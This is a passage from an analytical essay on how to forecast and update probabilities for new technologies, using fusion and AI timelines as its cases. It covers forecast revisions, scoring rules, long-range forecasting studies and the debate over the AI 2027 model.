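These are points on a smooth curve fitted to scattered remarks by different people, so they don't show anyone revising a forecast. Takeda and colleagues also counted jokes, such as one author's remark that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy, which they recorded as a forecast of 50 years. When they fitted straight lines instead, they found no statistically significant trend.

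So the receding date doesn't show whether fusion's forecasters were irrational, because hardly any of them gave a probability. If Bhabha's two decades were a median, he thought there was a 50% chance that fusion would take longer. Someone who gave 90% to arrival within 20 years in 1955, again in 1975 and again in 1995 would have been wrong three times running, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance by his own figures. Turchi remembers "countless briefings and promises", and people who make promises to funders have a reason to name early dates. But some supporters of fusion say that governments never provided the money the early dates assumed, and a year without success is weaker evidence against a technology if little was spent on it that year.

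The industry's own forecasts need similar care. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of fusion companies expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s, and presents this as a rise in confidence from just over two thirds in 2021. But World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) put the figure for 2025 at 84%, so unless the wording of the question changed, confidence fell in the past year. The share of companies that expect fusion by a given date also isn't the probability that it will arrive by then, and these companies have a reason to sound optimistic because they are raising money.

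### What one good result is worth

When positive evidence arrives, forecasters disagree mostly about likelihoods. Suppose three analysts each give a 30% chance that AI will be able to replace a software company's engineers by 2030. A new system then completes, unaided, programming tasks that take a skilled engineer a month. All three think there was an 80% chance of seeing this by now if replacement will come by 2030. They disagree about how likely it was if replacement won't come by then.

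| The analyst's view of the test | Chance of the result if replacement comes later | Likelihood ratio | New credence in replacement by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks are most of the job | 0.2 | 4 | 63% |
| AI will master such tasks years before the rest of the job | 0.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| The answers had leaked into the training data | 0.8 | 1 | 30% |

All three have conditionalized correctly. An impressive result is not evidence to someone who thought it equally likely under either hypothesis, and an analyst who says "I'm not updating on this" may mean only that the result seemed equally likely either way.

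Forecasters who extrapolate a trend face the same problem in another form. The research group METR measures how long a programming task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, an AI system can complete with a given success rate. At 80% success, the Mythos preview's figure in May 2026 was the three hours mentioned earlier. How long until AI can do without human programmers? In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time in which this length doubles from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the length he thought necessary from three years to one. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the wait from May 2026 would be:

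| | Doubling time stays fixed | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimates | 60 months | 38 months |
| New estimates | 38 months | 25 months |

Every cell uses the same measurement of three hours. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that people strongly disagree about how far the trend will accelerate, and that no one knows what task length would be enough, if any would. It now favors extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

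### Five results that are really one

A company usually announces a new model with a page of test scores. Suppose the analyst with the likelihood ratio of 4 sees good scores on five programming tests. If she multiplies her odds by 4 for each one, her credence rises from 30% to 99.8%.

This is a mistake, because a model that does well on one programming test will probably do well on the others, whatever happens by 2030. After the first score, she should ask how likely the next one is *given the scores already seen*. If she puts this at 0.95 on the faster hypothesis and 0.9 on the slower, each extra score has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. All five scores together take her to 68%, barely above the 63% she reached with one.

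A forecaster can also count evidence twice when she lists her reasons for a revision. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons for theirs, including new data on Claude Opus 4.6 and a lower requirement for task length "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Using the same model in two reasons could be legitimate, since its score is evidence of how fast AI is improving and its usefulness in practice is evidence of how much improvement is needed. But if people found it impressive mainly because it handles long tasks, some of the evidence has been counted twice.

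In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this carries over to AI, forecasters probably react too much to each month's benchmark scores and too little to the rare result that should change their minds.

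### Updates a forecaster can see coming

A good Bayesian can sometimes predict which way she will update. Only the average change, weighted by probability, has to be zero, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4, explains why it is wrong to say, as people often do, that she would already have moved. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise. She can't raise it in advance because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

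The fusion forecaster, who was at 35% before the pilot's test, gave it a 40% chance of taking her up to 47.5% and a 60% chance of taking her down to about 26.7%. She should have expected to become more pessimistic, and yet

0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 0.267 = 0.35

A coherent forecaster can't give more than a 1 in *x* chance to her credence ever growing to *x* times its present level, because otherwise her present credence would be too low. A sceptic might give transformative AI a 2% chance by 2035, but admit she would go to 30% if AI systems ran a large company for a year without human help. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing that, she should already be at 6% or more. Carlsmith found a similar gap in his own estimates. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of less than 8% if such AI was built.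 When he imagined facing those systems, he expected to be far more frightened than a risk of that size would warrant.

Usually a person should expect evidence to move her towards what she already thinks is true, so a sceptic who keeps getting more worried has reason to doubt her earlier view. Carlsmith describes an exception, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. There will be a sign a mile downstream only if there is no waterfall. Her risk of death is 8%, and she should expect it to rise to 10%, because she will probably find no sign, even though she will probably survive. This reasoning wouldn't justify expecting a jump to 50%.

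All of this assumes that the forecaster trusts her later self to reason well. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash is more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to adopt that opinion now. Forecasters also have no obligation to defend an old estimate. If it was a mistake, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and changing it.

The martingale rule also applies to the probability of arrival *by a fixed date*, but not to the median date, which is what people usually quote. In the unknown-rate model, the forecaster's median starts at year 12. There is a 45% chance that the technology arrives by year 10, and a 55% chance that it doesn't and her median moves to year 32. Averaged over both cases, she should expect her median at year 10 to be about year 19, seven years later than where it started. She can foresee this drift and still be coherent.

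### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale rule into a test that requires no knowledge of the topic being forecast. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

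The proof takes one line. When a credence moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

and since *q* equals *p* on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose someone is about to see two coin tosses and gives a 25% chance to two heads. We can measure how much her credence moves by squaring each change and adding the squares. Half the time the first toss is tails, and her credence falls to 0, for a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. If someone keeps changing her mind without becoming surer, her credence has moved too much.

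Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their credences moved 20% more than they should have. People whose credences moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

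The test needs a lot of data. For one question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, the paper proves that a Bayesian's total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds only 0.04, so a forecaster could make 67 of them without exceeding that limit. A more powerful version of the test pools many questions, and the paper advises against using it when the total movement is below 3. The test also misses some obvious faults. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, because the right-hand side of the equation is zero whenever *p* is 0.5.

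For technology forecasts, the test's most important limitation is that it needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a person reports only an expected value, such as her expected inflation for next year, no sequence of revisions is too volatile to be Bayesian, because the possible values might be very far apart. Judging her revisions also requires knowing her variance. Similarly, a series of median dates can't be tested without knowing how widely the forecaster's probability was spread around them.

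### What the revisions of AI forecasts show

In 2020 a Metaculus user called Anthony posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system has to meet several requirements, including solving the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder reported that the median forecast once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. At the end of August 2025 the median was 19 April 2027. It had moved to 17 October 2027 two months later, and to 23 August 2028 by late July 2026. By late October 2026 it was back to 3 September 2027, according to Metaculus.

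The sharp shortening of timelines was a big surprise by the forecasters' own standards. If they had earlier given a 5% chance to arrival by January 2026, they should have put the chance of that estimate ever reaching 50% at no more than 1 in 10. But coherent forecasters do sometimes face surprises that large, and this was largely a single surprise about how capable language models had become.

Non-arrival alone could explain the drift to August 2028, without any discouraging news about AI. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Once January had passed without arrival, they had to scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The new median is the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance of arrival, halfway between the old median and the old 75% point. If the probability between those two points was spread evenly, this date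 falls in November 2028, and somewhat earlier if more of the probability was near the beginning. Their return to 2027 needs another explanation, such as good results or a change in who was forecasting. Metaculus combines the views of many people, some of whom join late or stop updating, so its median can move even if no individual changes her mind.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025 its new model forecast an "automated coder" for May 2031, and its dates were about four years later than the old model's, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki). An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his personal median for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028, and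 in August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

Isshiki attributes the December change to a revision of the model, which now included limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The martingale rule doesn't apply to that change, because the group was correcting its reasoning. The April change was mostly a response to new measurements. Revising in both directions is mildly reassuring, since a forecaster who always moves the same way may be slow to accept something she could have foreseen. But it doesn't prove good judgement, because Augenblick and Rabin's test penalises going back and forth without becoming surer.

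A run of revisions in one direction does not by itself show that a forecaster updates too slowly. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, each quiet day should raise a forecaster's confidence in his victory a little. She should therefore expect a long series of small rises, balanced by the chance of a sudden collapse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. This is good evidence that they underestimated progress in that period, and it gives anyone who relied on their forecasts a reason to revise. But they were all predicting the same course of events, so their errors were not independent and are closer to one failed forecast than to hundreds. Showing that they habitually update too slowly would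 require their probabilities on many unrelated questions.

### Will forecasters come to agree?

Bayesians often reply to complaints about arbitrary priors that evidence will eventually swamp the priors, and several theorems support this reply. Joseph Doob's work in the 1940s implies that a person who keeps conditionalizing on new evidence should be certain that her credence in a claim will converge, and that it will converge to the truth if the evidence would eventually decide the matter. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have zero probability and keep receiving the same evidence, both should be certain that their forecasts of all future events will become arbitrarily close.

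The convergence theorems hold only under certain conditions. If one person gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible, they may never agree, however much evidence arrives. Convergence to the truth also requires what *Divisible Updating* calls a "correctly specified" model, meaning roughly that the truth is among the hypotheses considered. Forecasters of new technologies can't take this for granted. Each person's certainty that she will converge is only her own credence of 1, so the theorems can't reassure someone who doubts her whole approach.

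Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems do not limit how long forecasters can take to agree. Suppose one forecaster uses the unknown-rate model with 12 and a colleague uses it with 120. They give arrival in the next ten years a chance of 45% and 8%, respectively. After 50 years without arrival, the figures are 14% and 6%. Both fall to roughly 1% only after about a thousand years. If the technology arrives in year 15, they will agree at once that it has arrived, but too late to help a ministry that needed to know in year 5.

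Two forecasters who disagree could agree sooner if there were intermediate events, such as a pilot plant's test, whose likelihoods they both accepted. The three analysts who saw the same programming result did not agree on its likelihoods, so their estimates moved from a shared 30% to 63%, 36% and 30%.

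## Whether forecasts that cannot be checked deserve numbers

If evidence can take decades to bring two forecasters into agreement, a ministry has to choose between them in the meantime, and the natural way is to compare their records. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that, for the risk of human extinction from AI, there is no useful record and nothing else can replace it. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic: counting similar cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

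### No similar cases and no theory

Counting past cases works well for car insurance. Insurers who use different sets of past accidents might disagree by 20% about a driver's risk, which is close enough for business. Counting is harder in politics. No country had left the eurozone when people began to forecast a Greek exit, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. People have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

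The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such forecasts earlier that year in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where he gives 50% both to a fair coin and to a process he knows nothing about. By the same rule, he argues, someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If that sounds absurd, it is because people do know relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI seems more likely to than a trivial invention.

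The 50% rule fails here as it did for arrival dates, since ten different catastrophes can't each have a 50% chance of ending the world first. But Alexander is right that people always know something, even when there is no good reference class. They know enough to rule out 50%. It is much less clear that they know enough to choose between 1% and 0.01%, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about choices like that.

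Deduction can work even for a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help physicists calculate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that human-level AI would need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call this assumption far more tenuous than the physics of asteroids, and add that it doesn't address loss of control.

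Both complaints are weaker against forecasts of when AI will arrive. Loss of control is irrelevant to those forecasts, and the brain comparison, though shaky, does bear on the timing. Using a reference class of ambitious technologies, Davidson estimated first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year, which is a wide range but narrower than that of the extinction estimates.

### Guesses, words and numbers

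Without similar cases or a theory, the forecaster can only offer a guess. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the AI experts put it above 12% and a quarter below 0.25%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

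They conclude that experts are turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and that everyone should stop pretending to quantify. Alexander's defence of numbers as clearer words answers this well. Suppose engineers report that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. The same words would fit a trip to Pluto by then, which might just be possible if everything went right, and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which would break the known laws of physics. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. If the engineers leave out the number, they are still guessing at the probability, and the agency has to guess which one they meant.

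Alexander also cites studies showing that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. Those studies use questions whose answers later became known. Nobody has similar evidence for forecasts of extinction, so a forecaster who puts its probability at 0.38% states her opinion clearly but hasn't shown that the second digit makes the forecast more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a number can make a forecast seem better supported than it is. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would rightly ask for evidence. Alexander would agree, since he compares "this scientist gives it 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real", a statement that points to arguments without being one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely accept his view that one-time events can have probabilities, but they disagree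 with him about how good the arguments behind the AI estimates are.

### Would a track record settle it?

Alexander's best evidence that the numbers mean something is the record of Samotsvety, a forecasting team that wins competitions and makes money on prediction markets. If the team gave a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached, an oil trader could use that figure, use his own, or add five points to the team's. Over many such questions, he would do best by using the team's figures unchanged. Alexander sees no reason not to call a number a "probability" if it works like one in every useful respect.

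This is persuasive for impeachments, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting skill may not transfer to other kinds of events. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her. They think extinction by AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have been tested on.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument, which would apply even if skill did transfer. Suppose that two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long list of events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true chance. G does too, except that he gives 1% whenever the true chance is lower than that. They estimate that under the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that F's total score is better. Under the log score, where the penalty is minus the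 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take around a hundred million.

The numbers are so large because G's probability is wrong for only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. F's average advantage under the log score is about 0.000025 per event, while a single event with a 50% chance gives either forecaster a penalty of 0.69.

But much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events, so that G may be luckier with his list. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99 out of 100 events, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score. If the list includes only events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand forecasts are enough. Around five of those events will happen, compared with the ten implied by G's forecasts.

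Someone with a thousand resolved rare events could detect a habit of overestimating small risks, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling it "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has a thousand rare events that resemble extinction by AI, and their conclusion therefore holds for the case they care about.

They also think that scoring rules lead forecasters to exaggerate small risks, because the log score penalizes a forecast of 0% infinitely if the event happens. Consider a forecaster who gives a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. She maximizes her expected log score by reporting the average, about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the figure she thinks most likely. But by the law of total probability, 0.1% is her credence, and a ministry would need that figure to weigh costs against benefits. It would mislead only a reader who thought she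 had ruled out one in a million, and she could prevent that by publishing the range as well.

### From extinction to arrival dates

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often involve probabilities like 35%, and errors in such probabilities are much easier to detect. Suppose every question on a list has a 35% chance of resolving yes. One forecaster says 35% each time, and a rival always gives a higher number. The table shows how many independent questions it takes for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

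| The rival always says | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 36% | about 25,000 |
| 45% | about 250 |
| 55% | about 60 |
| 65% | about 30 |

Thirty or sixty questions is a realistic number, and a ministry rarely needs to know whether the true probability is 35% or 36%. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million therefore matters little for the middle of a distribution over dates. It matters more at the early end, where a forecaster might give the technology a 1% chance of arriving within the year.

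The counts in the table assume independent questions, but most forecasts about AI are right or wrong together. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the long wait also applies, since a forecast for 2050 may not resolve until then. One proposal for avoiding the wait is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for AI, especially now that anyone can look up the medians from the 2022 tournament and stay close to them.

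### How long-range forecasts have done

The longest test of stated probabilities uses forecasts that Tetlock collected himself. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. After the last forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using average Brier scores, where lower is better.

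| | Share that changed | Always say "no change" | Always give the share that changed | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
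| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, both specialists and non-specialists beat a rule that used the actual number of changes, which forecasters could not have known. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within that time and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders.

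This refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it offers little support for forecasts of fusion or AI. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The forecasters had about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and admit to "loading the methodological dice". A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well forecasters distinguished the countries that changed from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.97 on the 25-year nuclear questions and generalists scored 0.89. The follow-up suggests that scores this high reflect both easy questions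 and gifted forecasters.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which raises the problem of rare events again. Nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. Even if the true risk was 5% every year, there was a 28% chance of no war between 1997 and 2022.

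There are larger collections of old technology forecasts, but they test something else. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes how he searched on Open Philanthropy's behalf for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few retrospective studies, including Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), and judged that all of them had serious limitations. He then paid Fye's team for a follow-up study on long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from as well.

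Forecasters in these collections rarely said how confident they were, so the studies can show how often dated predictions came true, but they provide little evidence about probabilities. If half of a person's predictions come true, her calibration is excellent if she was 50% sure of each and terrible if she was 90% sure. Grading forecasts only as true or false also discards information. One 1972 forecast in the follow-up was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was false, but it was much better than many vague predictions that someone could later call true.

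Muehlhauser also complains that few studies have a baseline. Anyone can build up an impressive record by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion. Unless readers know how a simple rule would have done on the same questions, they can't tell whether a good record reflects skill or easy questions.

### What the tournament's first results show

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has probabilities, technology questions and baselines, but its results so far cover only about three years. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that almost everyone underestimated progress on AI.

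| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1. But they mostly reflect a single surprise about language models, so the fair ratio is far lower. The forecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, which suggests they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their forecasts ranged from 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) to 0.60 million (domain experts), and the actual total was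 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual didn't beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. It probably beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

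The most important result for a ministry deciding whom to believe about extinction is that accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The record so far therefore doesn't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about transfer. They had also advised anyone who used the estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that experts forecast worse. The tournament counts against that reason, since experts did as well overall and better on AI.

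None of this evidence tests probabilities for the arrival of a technology decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues tested probabilities over 25 years, but on world politics. The retrospective studies cover technology over long periods, but include few probabilities. The tournament includes probabilities about technology, but only over three years.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

Some forecasters build models to try to improve on guesses. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, came with a model that forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and at a thirtieth of the cost. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) went through its code and objected more to the model's structure than to the date it forecast.

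One version of the model extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. That length starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. In about 40% of the model's runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In those runs the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 45 months. The task length therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever the starting length and whatever length a superhuman coder must reach.

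The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used requirements of 10 years and 1.5 months, respectively. The table counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out the model's further adjustments for cost and for AI speeding up its own development.

| Start and requirement | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
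| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| One nanosecond to a trillion years | 416 months | 45 months |

In the right-hand column, a requirement 80 times as demanding adds only eight months. A Reddit user changed the starting point in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still in 2026, with a median of 2035.

titotal accepts that the curve might be a usable approximation over a short period, but sees no good reason to pick it over countless others that also grow faster than an exponential. The original model also treated the 10% as known exactly, although it was among the most influential numbers in it. One of the arguments for accelerating growth was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make real progress slower than it looked, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

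Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes and conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but they defended publishing the model. They said that not all its parts could yet be tested against data, and that leaving out every factor without data would omit things that matter. They thought it was probably the "least bad" timelines model available and invited others to build a better one. A revised version gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to different views of how closely a forecasting model has to match past data.

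"Least bad" is a comparison, and the best of several poor models may deserve little trust. A forecaster can allow for that without discarding it. Suppose she gives the revised model a 30% chance of being roughly right, takes 35% as its forecast for the end of 2027, and would otherwise say 5%. Her own forecast is then

0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.14

This number is much more modest than the model's, and it shows that most of her forecast depends on her judgement of the model. The critics were right that a casual reader could easily have mistaken the original graphs for a simple extrapolation of data.

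Publishing the model let readers inspect it and change its assumptions, which they could not have done with a bare announcement that superhuman coders might come soon. titotal could find the fault because the code was available. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that accepts much of the critique, mentions that its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code, since that assumption looked suspicious.

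### Partial tests

A forecaster who can't test the date she predicts can still test her predictions for the years before it. For example, the two curves in the *AI 2027* model cover the years before a superhuman coder arrives, so forecasters can compare them with METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 7 months.

| Time since early 2025 | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
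|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1 hour | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 24 months | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 months | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

In May 2026, about 14 months after the start, the figure for the Mythos preview was about three hours. That is strong evidence against the 7-month trend but nearly useless for choosing between the other two curves, because these measurements are too rough to separate 2.2 hours from 2.9. By early 2027 the curves will be far enough apart to distinguish, provided that someone has tests with long enough tasks.

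Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, and agree that a good record on some AI milestones is evidence of skill on others. But they worry that milestones precise enough to check are often too narrow to matter, like the graduate exams in Metaculus's question about parity. Similarly, reaching the right task length on METR's tests wouldn't show that AI can do an AI researcher's job. Narayanan and Kapoor would like forecasters to predict effects on jobs or military spending instead, although those are harder to define.

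Some milestones provide little evidence unless they happen. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, that favours the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, that favours the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* sets out a plan to compare the same people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would directly test whether short-range skill carries over to longer forecasts.

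Conditional forecasts can expose a disagreement that a single number hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first gave the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survived, a 90% chance of getting the weapons. The second swapped those two numbers. The regime did survive, which favoured the second person by 4.5 to 1. It then tested a weapon in 2006, which favoured the first by the same ratio. Their overall forecasts earned the same score, but the first had been badly wrong about the regime's survival and the second about the weapons. A forecaster of AI could similarly separate the chance that companies keep increasing their spending from the chance that AGI arrives if they do. If spending stops growing, however, the second forecast can't be scored.

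Consistency checks can begin at once because they need no outcomes. The simplest is that the chance of arrival by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2040. A stricter check, which Tetlock and colleagues used, starts from a person's five-year forecast and assumes that the risk stays the same. Someone who gives 20% for the next five years should then give 1 − 0.8² = 36% for ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% for 25. Their forecasters' answers for 10 and 25 years differed from this rule by an average of 8 points. When the five-year forecast was 10% or more, most people's forecasts for the longer periods were lower than the rule implies, though nuclear specialists came closest to it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay too close to their first number.

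For a new technology, a forecast can be lower than that rule implies even if the forecaster has made no mistake. The unknown-rate model from earlier gives a 29% chance of arrival within 5 years. The constant-risk rule would then give 82% within 25 years, but the model gives 68%, because each year without an arrival makes a low rate more likely. A ministry that applied the rule mechanically would penalize a coherent forecaster for being uncertain about the rate. It should ask her how she got from one figure to the other before concluding that she made an error.

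## Possibilities nobody has thought of, and questions without sharp meaning

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong because the technology arrives by a route she had not listed. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses she has already listed, but it does not cover what to do when someone thinks of a new one.

Suppose she is sure that someone will eventually build a commercial fusion plant, and she sorts the possibilities by the kind of machine the first one will use. She gives 50% to machines that hold the hot fuel in place with magnets, 30% to machines that compress it with lasers, and 20% to "something else". "Something else" is a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the named possibilities is true.

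### What "something else" predicts

She needs the catch-all because conditionalization cannot raise a probability from zero. If she had given magnets and lasers 100% between them, a third route would have stayed at zero however promising it looked.

But the catch-all is hard to use. To forecast arrival by 2050, she needs its probability under each hypothesis. She puts this at 60% for magnets and 40% for lasers, and together they contribute 42 percentage points. "Something else" adds between 0 and 20 more, depending on how soon the unknown machine would be ready. Her forecast is therefore between 42% and 62%, and she can't study the unknown machine to narrow the range.

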